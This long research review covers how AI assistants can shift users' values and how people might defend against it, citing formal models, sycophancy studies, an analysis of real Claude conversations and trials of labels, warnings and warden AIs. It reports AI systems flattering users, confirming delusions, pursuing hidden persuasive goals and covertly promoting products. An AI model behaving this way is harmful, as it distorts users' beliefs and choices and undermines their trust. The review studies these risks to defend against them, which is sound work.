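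Suppose attackers convert 1% of unconverted people each month, and friends win back 1% of the converted. In the long run, half the population will be converted. If the converts' AIs cut the rate at which friends win them back to 0.1%, the converted share rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, even though attackers still convert people at the same rate. If everyone else's AIs also cut the conversion rate to 0.1%, the share returns to half. Capable defenders therefore make things worse only if they protect converts better than unconverted people. Wei Dai's point that simple values are easier to protect suggests that they would.

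### Choosing which version of the person to serve

Lena's AI would be harder to capture if it served some version of her that Oskar couldn't reach. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for comparing the options. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as one fixed reward function, which scores each thing an AI might do. In this model, the function can change, including through the AI's own actions.

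At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action affects the next *s* and *θ*, and each *θ* has its own reward function. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way for the AI to behave is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their simplest example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate it at +100. If doing nothing rates 0 and the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps gives a total of −100 + 100(*n* − 1). This is positive from the third step, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

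The model compares eight notions of what it would mean to serve Bob.

| Whose scores count | What the AI does if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each moment, with the AI planning only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
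| Those Bob would have had if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone |
| Those of one version of Bob, chosen as the right one | Depends on the version |
| Those of every Bob he could become, all of whom must do at least as well as with an inactive AI | Leaves him alone |

The notions that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. One of them, planning only one step ahead, leads an AI to supply clickbait because it pleases people at once. A far-sighted AI would not supply it, because it annoys them later.

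Freezing Bob's values at the start protects him only if nobody has manipulated him beforehand, and the same is true of advance consent. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI records his values, the AI will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind.

An AI that keeps serving a person's original values can even end up changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to pursue it. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

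A less rigid option would let values change as long as the person's earlier self would approve. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks her AI to help her eat healthily. The AI has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up contentedly eating junk food, which would have horrified her when she made the request. Giving the earlier Alice a veto would prevent this. But someone brought up to despise a group of people might use the same veto to avoid ever coming to like them.

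Updating the veto would leave room for growth, but it would also let an attacker succeed by working slowly. Suppose Lena's AI checks each change against what she would have accepted a week earlier, and she would always have accepted a shift of up to 2 points on a 100-point scale. If Oskar moves her by 1 point a week, he will move her 52 points in a year without any objection.

The AI could instead serve the values Lena would reach after ideal reflection. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If the reflection starts from who Lena was before she met Oskar, he can't easily change what she would conclude. But somebody has to decide what counts as ideal reflection, and that choice partly determines her conclusions.

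The idealised person might also go wrong. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that they might decide they were probably living in a simulation and act differently as a result. Wei Dai added that they might put their own interests ahead of the real person's. A commenter under one of his posts thought that reflection itself is dangerous and that instincts keep it in check. For example, someone might reason their way to a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people, and stop only because it feels wrong.

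The values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing are a poor guide when someone else is trying to change them. If Lena's AI does nothing, Oskar converts her, so an AI that served the values she would have had without its help would serve the movement. If the AI also had to leave the development of her values unaltered, protecting her from Oskar would break that rule. Carroll and colleagues designed these notions to limit an AI's own influence, and they are poorly suited to defending someone against anyone else's.

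It may also become impossible to work out what people would have valued without AI. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* argues that this question will get harder as humans and AIs become more closely involved. People will also disagree about how much the answer matters, since the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

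The last notion in the table avoids having to favour one version of the person. It lets the AI influence someone only if every version of them it could produce would do at least as well as if the AI were inactive. This gives every possible version a veto, which in practice often prevents the AI from doing anything. For example, Lena's AI couldn't delay her transfer, because one of the people she could become is the committed believer Oskar hopes to create, who would resent any delay.

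Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either allow influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that these failures can happen but don't establish how often they would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

They also found that the mathematics can't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable. If the −100 stands for a child's first piano lessons and the +100 for an adult's pleasure in playing, Bob's numbers also fit a good teacher. Somebody has to supply the distinction between teaching and manipulation, which Wei Dai thought defenders lacked.

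### Treating the person's judgement as evidence

Christiano sketched another approach in his discussion with Wei Dai, in which the AI tries to act on the judgement its principal would reach after deliberating well. The AI can't observe that judgement, so it treats what the principal says as evidence about it. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably shift its estimate in any direction, because the AI will expect the attempt and allow for it.

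Suppose Lena's AI is estimating how highly she would rate the movement after good deliberation. Its starting guess is 0, with a variance of 1. Her stated rating differs from that ideal rating because of ordinary errors, caused by things like haste or tiredness, which also have a variance of 1. The best estimate gives her stated rating a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. If she rates the movement at +3, the AI estimates 1.5.

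Now suppose Oskar may have shifted Lena's view by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4. The errors in her rating then have a total variance of 5, so the weight falls to 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6, and the AI's estimate drops to 0.5. If Oskar adds 2 points to her rating, he moves this AI's estimate by a third of a point, compared with 1 point for an AI that doesn't allow for his influence.

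The drawback is that the AI now gives less weight to what the person it serves says. If Oskar is honest and Lena has thought carefully about the movement, she would have to rate it at +9 to bring her AI's estimate back to 1.5.

Repeating herself would hardly help, because any shift Oskar caused would affect every statement she made. Ten separate statements would raise the weight only from 1/6 to just under 1/5, and more would never take it past 1/5. If nobody had manipulated her, ten statements would average out most of the ordinary errors and raise the weight from 1/2 to about 0.91.

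As the AI gives less weight to Lena's judgement, it relies more on the starting guess it got from training. Some of her control over her AI therefore passes to the company that made it. An attacker who can't change Lena's values might also gain by making her look manipulated, so that her AI disregards what she says.

Christiano acknowledged several gaps in the sketch. Nobody has defined good deliberation, and an AI that defers to its principal does more than treat their judgement as evidence. For instance, if Lena's AI has to obey her direct orders, giving her opinions less weight doesn't change what it must do. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about what she would conclude, and an attacker may know things about those people that her AI doesn't.

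The approach still has an advantage over freezing her values. It reduces an attacker's influence without ignoring everything she has learned since some fixed date, and the AI can restore the weight if it learns that Oskar was honest.

### When the person's own AI changes their values

An AI can also change its principal's values without any attacker, which was the first of Wei Dai's two problems. Besides wrong but irresistible arguments, he worried that AIs might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. An AI trying to find out what somebody most enjoys may also, in effect, search for inputs on which their values fail, and produce something like a much stronger version of today's addictive games.

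Wei Dai accepted that new technology would cause some of this even without AI. He expected AI to make it worse by bringing such inventions faster than people learn to handle them.

Nobody can yet test this on AIs as capable as the ones he had in mind. But researchers have measured smaller changes caused by today's assistants, sometimes when the assistants were trying to be neutral. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked where they lived. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

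Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think and never to recommend a decision or promote a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

People who had talked to an AI put more weight on personal aims, relative to their obligations to others, than the readers did. The gap between their ratings of the two kinds of value shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, mostly because they gave more importance to values like achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

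A shift that fades within one task is much less than value capture. People were probably thinking about different values for a while, not changing what they valued overall. The shift could still matter to someone who accepted the job before it wore off. The comparison also can't show that AI caused the shift, since a ten-minute conversation with a friend might have had the same effect.

Assistants that flatter people have larger effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts in which someone had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the forum had voted that they did. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

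In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that Cheng and colleagues had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences.

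This comparison leaves some doubt about which AI changed people's minds, because part of the difference may have come from the other AI persuading people that they were in the wrong. The researchers also asked people straight after the conversation what they would do, but did not measure whether anyone apologised.

More worryingly, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would therefore reward it for flattery, even if nobody there wanted to influence anyone.

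A sycophantic defender would also help an attacker. Once Oskar had made Lena enthusiastic about the movement, an AI that had learned to agree with her would tell her she was right. It could do this while she still had doubts, when an honest opinion might have made a difference.

### Evidence from real conversations

The largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), comes mainly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

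Only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. In many of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted or had a divine mission. Severe risks to moral judgement or to actions were rarer still, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations daily with a severe risk of distorting beliefs.

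Moderate cases were much more common in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The conversations that put users' moral judgement at risk are the closest to Wei Dai's concern. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them.

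Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of Claude distorting a user's value judgements.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weak evidence that value capture never happened. They could detect such a change only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed completely has no reason to regret it, so the method would miss the most successful cases. It would also miss gradual changes, because the researchers examined each conversation separately.

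Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any kind, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They did so much less often than average for conversations showing distorted actions or value judgements, probably because the signs of these often included regret.

Risky conversations also became more common in feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had begun to leave feedback.

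To find out whether training would correct the problem, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and whose scores an assistant is trained to maximise. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but its choices were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so it gave users little protection.

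These figures describe one company's assistant and rely on an AI to judge each conversation. They suggest that today's assistants seriously mislead only a small share of users, many of whom ask for the reassurance they get. The preference for flattery matters more than the low rates for the contest between attackers and defenders, because a defender sometimes has to disagree with the person it protects.

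### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano's proposal to decouple deliberation from competition would make value capture less profitable. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what the future should be like. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out their differences, but they would have to halt any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. Christiano prefers to let their AIs continue the competition, earning money, fighting wars if necessary and keeping Alice and Bob safe. Alice and Bob could take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, then tell their AIs how to use whatever influence they had gained.

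Under this plan, an attacker who converted Alice halfway through her deliberation would gain little immediately, because her AI wouldn't commit her resources to any cause until she had finished. But her AI would then commit everything she owned to the cause she had settled on, so a patient attacker could gain much more by influencing her final conclusion.

The plan also assumes that Alice can stay out of the competition in the meantime. A commenter objected that competition would keep producing strange new situations in which her AI didn't know what she wanted. The AI would have to ask her, and she would have to settle difficult questions during the conflict she was trying to avoid.

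Christiano saw another drawback. Competition currently limits the influence of people who reason badly, because they tend to lose to people with more accurate beliefs. If Bob's community has terrible habits of thought and its AIs protect its wealth anyway, the community could devote enormous resources to a conclusion that makes no sense. Christiano still favoured separating deliberation from competition on balance, but he found the loss of this check frightening.

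He admitted that the proposal fails to handle persuasion, because Alice and Bob have to talk to deliberate, and each can use the conversation to influence the other. This also gives both a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, perhaps by handing their thinking over to an AI they don't trust, even though they would rather take their time.

Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't learn much from each other. When they met again, neither would know whether the other had spent the time preparing to manipulate them. Christiano suggested that they might share detailed records of their histories, or join new communities of people whose backgrounds everyone could trust. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, though each would still need a way to tell whether the other was keeping the agreement.

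He expected this to be messy and wished he had a better account of how people could deliberate well despite it. Another commenter thought that small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but that mistrust would keep them from sharing what they learned with the rest of the world.

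## How well protective measures work in trials

Most of the protective measures that researchers have tested on people are much simpler than the defenders discussed so far: a label, a short warning, or a second AI that comments on the conversation. The attacker is usually a chatbot instructed to change an opinion or steer a choice in one session, which is much easier to defend against than months of friendly conversation.

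### Labels

One simple measure is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others were told, falsely, that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by about 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a reduction of much more than 2 points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

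Some other experiments have found that people respond less favorably to messages when told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. But people's opinion of a message can differ from its effect on them. In another experiment from the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

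Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label of this kind on 1,500 British adults, using 60 policy issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the levers study. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

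Telling people that a message is aimed at them doesn't seem to help much either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with between 432 and 669 participants each. People rated political advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive than others, and a pop-up pointing out the match had no meaningful effect on those ratings. The studies were large enough that they would probably have detected a reduction of 5%. But they measured only how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether anyone changed their mind.

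### Telling people what the persuader wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label and the chatbot's instructions, so these people knew which position it would argue for, what method it would use, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points, about half its size in the other groups. People argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so they didn't protect themselves by leaving early.

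This measure works only if attackers publish their real instructions, voluntarily or because someone can force them to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may stop paying attention to disclosures after seeing many of them.

A general warning doesn't depend on the attacker. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the AI would take. This detail made no measurable difference. Across both experiments, the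 warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%.

When Orchinik and Rand pooled the same results in points, the reduction was smaller than 48%, at 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two calculations probably give different weight to the two experiments. Extreme answers also tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice, even without any persuasion. Because the AI nearly always argued against people's starting position, the 8.4 points include some of this drift. A warning can't reduce that drift, so it may have blocked a larger share of the actual persuasion than these figures suggest.

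A general warning, like a limit on the length of messages, doesn't require Christiano's AI to decide whether his acquaintance is manipulating him. But it would probably make Christiano warier of honest friends too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's overall trust in AI, but they didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist an AI that gives them good advice.

Disclosure worked less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly picking a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When an ordinary search page ranked these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. Another group was warned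 that the chatbot would promote some products and saw those products marked as sponsored, but 55.5% still chose one. This 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, although the standard errors also allow for a reduction of about 12 percentage points.

People may have had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were as good as the others on average. Someone who liked the sound of one lost nothing by taking it. People would have a much better reason to doubt a chatbot if they found out that a political campaign had told it to hide its goal.

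Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide that they were promoting anything. This reduced the chatbots' influence far more than the labels did. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. A defence that forces attackers to be discreet could therefore protect people even if it rarely catches anyone. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about Christiano's messages, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection had to influence him slowly.

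### Inoculation

Psychologists have also tried to prepare people before they meet a manipulator. In the 1960s, William McGuire compared this to vaccination, reasoning that someone who has seen a weakened version of a misleading argument should be better at resisting the full version later. Researchers now mostly teach people to recognise techniques, such as scapegoating, instead of particular arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second videos teaching this skill in ad slots.

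In a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people by Simchon and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But most of the research covers short periods. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately after the inoculation.

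Individual studies show that the benefit can be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but made no clear difference to how well they judged three other kinds of climate statement. In five experiments with 7,286 people, Pennycook and colleagues found that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

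These experiments used fixed material such as social media posts. *AI Watchdog*, the trip-planning experiment with dark patterns, also tested inoculation against a chatbot's steering in conversation. Thirty people first read a briefing on five kinds of dark pattern, and another 30 read the briefing and wrote an example of their own. The two groups followed the chatbot's steered suggestions 60.0% and 59.3% of the time, respectively, compared with 71.7% for 30 people who had no help. Writing an example seems to have added nothing to the briefing. The reduction of about 12 points in both groups would be useful if it were real, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

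Orchinik and Rand's trial of a warning is better evidence that preparation can work against a chatbot, because it included far more people. The warning is simpler than inoculation because it contains no examples of manipulation techniques. That may be an advantage against an AI that can switch to a technique nobody has described.

### Warnings during the conversation

The other two groups in *AI Watchdog* got no briefing. A cartoon dog sat beside the chat window and barked when a detector flagged a suspected dark pattern in the chatbot's behavior. The dog named the pattern and asked a question about the exchange, such as whether the person wanted to reconsider a recommendation. One group could dismiss the question and carry on, while the other had to write an answer first.

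A dismissible warning reduced compliance with steered suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. Of the four measures, only this one had a statistically significant effect. The effect was clearest for an overpriced hotel, which 50% of people chose without help and 13% chose with the warning.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the written answer to give the strongest protection, because making people stop and think has reduced their reliance on AI in simpler tasks. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, not significantly different from compliance in the group without help or the group with the dismissible warning. They suggest that writing an answer may take attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

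The detector's many false alarms complicate the main result because they may have made people more reluctant to accept any of the chatbot's suggestions. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they don't show how much good advice people also rejected. The trip was also imaginary, and people might examine a hotel more carefully if they had to pay for it.

### Noticing manipulation without resisting it

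The dismissible warning changed what people did but didn't make them more likely to report manipulation. People who had the warning flagged 4.3% of the scripted dark patterns, about the same as the 3.7% flagged by the group without help, and both groups later rated the amount of manipulation similarly. The two groups that read a briefing flagged somewhat more, but the evidence that they resisted the chatbot was weaker than for the warning group.

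People can resist a trick without recognising it. A warning can make someone compare the prices of two hotels, and the comparison is enough to change their choice, even if they never decide that the chatbot was biased.

Recognising a trick doesn't guarantee that people will resist it either, because the advice may still look good. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more than any other dark pattern, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. In Salvi and colleagues' shop, the labels and warning roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books, from 18% to 35%, but made little difference to what they chose.

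The people who are good at spotting manipulation may also not be the ones who are good at resisting it. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who did better on a test of spotting false headlines flagged slightly more dark patterns but followed the AI's advice about as often as everyone else. Participants who trusted AI more followed its advice more often. These links were weak, and the researchers measured trust after the conversation, so following the advice may have increased trust rather than the other way round.

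A defender should therefore judge its warnings by what people do, not by how many manipulative tricks they can name. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that if a warning changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, it is itself a second layer of persuasion, and that a company with bad intentions could use the same method to steer people. This is a problem for a defender that wants to respect people's judgement.

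### A second AI as adviser

The trial closest to Wei Dai's contest is *LLM Wardens* (2026), in which Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues set one AI to protect people from another. Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid it a high fee. The experiment also varied whether people had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private advice but couldn't block messages.

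The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the attacker.

The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the AI was honest. Whether a warden that is always on does more good than harm therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a bad decision is equally harmful whether the AI is manipulative or honest, at least about 20% of conversations must be manipulative for the warden to help overall, since 8.6/(35.0 + 8.6) is about 0.20. If falling for manipulation is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

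Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models playing the people. Without a warden, the attacker succeeded in 34.7% of conversations. A warden only as capable as the model it protected cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the attacker cut it to 10.8%. Simulated people were a poor guide to real ones in this study, so the exact rates matter less than how little the warden's ability changed them. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens. Perhaps much of the protection comes from making the target cautious, which takes much less skill than understanding the attack.

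This is the best evidence so far that a defender doesn't need to match its attacker. But the decisions had better and worse answers that a warden could work out from the information on the page. The hiring decision came closest to a question of values, because people had to weigh candidates' different strengths. In that decision, the warden reduced the attacker's success by only 19 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and it often mistook honest discussion of those strengths for steering. If the same thing happens in discussions of how to live, which worry Wei Dai most, a warden would protect people least in those discussions.

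The attackers were also ordinary models with instructions. They weren't trained against the warden and had no access to its advice, so they couldn't learn which messages would get past it.

### Competition between misaligned AIs

Competition among several self-interested AIs might protect a person even if none of them is loyal to that person. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under some conditions, a person who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way, can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI.

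In the main example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by drug companies about a patient who would gain 6 units of health from drug A and 4 from drug B. Each AI scores a prescription by the patient's health gain, plus 3 units if the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor wants | 6 | 4 |
| What company A's AI wants | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 |
| What company B's AI wants | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
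| Average of the two AIs | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Company B's AI would prefer the worse drug. But the average of the two AIs ranks the drugs correctly, because their biases cancel out enough to leave it exactly 1.5 above what the doctor wants for both drugs.

In general, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the user when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for the *i*-th AI. The condition is that, for some non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and constant *c*, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* approximately equals *u* for every action and every set of facts. Geometrically, the user's interests lie within the range that the AIs' interests span.

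The condition helps because any mistake by the user then hurts at least one AI. If the doctor wrongly prescribes drug B, the weighted total of the AIs' interests is lower than it could be, so at least one of them would gain by giving her the missing information. Here company A's AI would gain 5 units. If one AI could have told her enough to choose correctly, no arrangement in which both keep her ignorant is stable. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who makes some random errors, and for one who tests all the AIs and then picks one to use.

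The condition fails when the AIs share a bias. If both companies prefer that the doctor prescribe a drug, no weighting removes that preference, and neither AI gains from telling the doctor that the patient will recover without one. AIs could plausibly share biases because users reward flattery and every company wants people to keep using its assistant.

If one of the AIs is fully aligned with the user, the condition holds automatically, because that AI can have all the weight. But the theorem assumes a user with fixed goals who draws the right conclusion from everything she hears, so it doesn't settle the contest in the defender's favour. An AI can mislead such a user only by withholding information, which a rival can supply. Christiano's acquaintance wants to change his goals, which nobody in this model can do.

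The researchers tested whether the condition holds, but not whether it protects real people. Using opinion surveys, they found that a weighted mixture of several language models' answers matched human answers better than any single model's did. They also simulated companies competing for a user, and the simulated user did at least as well as the theory predicted. The COVID-19 debates discussed earlier are more direct evidence about people who hear two opposing AIs, though those debates concerned facts rather than values.

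### Restraints on the persuader

All these measures would be less necessary if the persuading AI were restrained. The company that makes a model is in the best position to restrain it, for instance with an instruction to be truthful like the one Costello and colleagues tested.

In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks. It planned to address persuasion instead through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

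A threshold for severe harm does not cover a lot of ordinary persuasion. Salvi and colleagues tested models from five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found no significant differences in how well they promoted the sponsored books, even when the models were instructed to hide the promotion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which concealed its goal from voters, ran on a 2026 OpenAI model. Buying the wrong e-book is not severe harm, but an attacker could do a lot of small-scale steering without coming near the threshold.

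Company rules also mostly stop working once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A company can refuse requests, look for suspicious use and close accounts only while it runs the model itself. Someone with their own copy can retrain it to stop refusing, or make it more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small Llama model. A developer could test an open model for manipulation before publishing it, but it can't take the model back if somebody later finds a better way to train it.

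### The effects side by side

The table lists each measure with the attack researchers tested it against. It doesn't rank the measures, because the attacks differ too much and some people would have made the choices the attackers wanted without any persuasion. None of the attackers could practise against the defence.

| Measure | Attack | Result without the measure | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
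| Label naming an AI author (Gallegos and colleagues) | One written message about a policy | Average shift of 9.7 points across all groups | No detectable difference |
| Label on an AI chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Short political conversation | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Short political conversation | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
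| General warning beforehand (Orchinik and Rand) | Short political conversation | 8.4-point shift | Shift smaller by 48%, or by 2.1 points when pooled in points |
| Pop-up about targeting (Carrella and colleagues) | Political advertisements matched to personality | Rated more persuasive than other advertisements | No meaningful difference |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Chatbot promoting certain books | 61.2% chose a promoted book | 55.5%, possibly chance |
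| Briefing on dark patterns (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Chatbot steering choices about a trip and a presentation | 71.7% compliance | 60.0%, possibly chance |
| Live warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | The same chatbot | 71.7% compliance | 53.7% |
| Live warning with a written answer (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | The same chatbot | 71.7% compliance | 63.0%, possibly chance |
| Second AI giving private advice (Wachowiak and colleagues) | AI with a hidden goal in four decisions | Attacker succeeded 65.4% of the time | 30.4% |
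| Instruction to be truthful (Costello and colleagues) | GPT-4o promoting a conspiracy theory | Belief rose by 11.9 points | Belief rose by 4.6 points |

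## How publics adapted to propaganda, advertising and cult recruitment

In trials of protective measures, persuader and target usually meet only once, so neither has time to learn from the other. Propagandists, advertisers and cult recruiters have faced the same publics for decades, so their history gives some evidence about whether defences catch up. Optimists argue that people have feared each new means of persuasion and then learned to live with it. *Risks from AI persuasion* is mainly a warning about persuasive AI, but it concedes part of this argument. Its author has the impression that most past worries about a decline in public reasoning were mistaken, and notes that people could fake photographs for years without causing much harm.

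### Radio in Germany

Radio let a politician speak to people across a country in their homes. German stations started in 1923 and mostly avoided politics until 1929, when the Weimar government began using them to defend itself against nationalist opponents. The government kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election, and his government kept every other party off the air except its coalition partner.

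*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses these two changes to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote, comparing how the vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. It estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The March difference is about a quarter of what the party had gained since November 1932.

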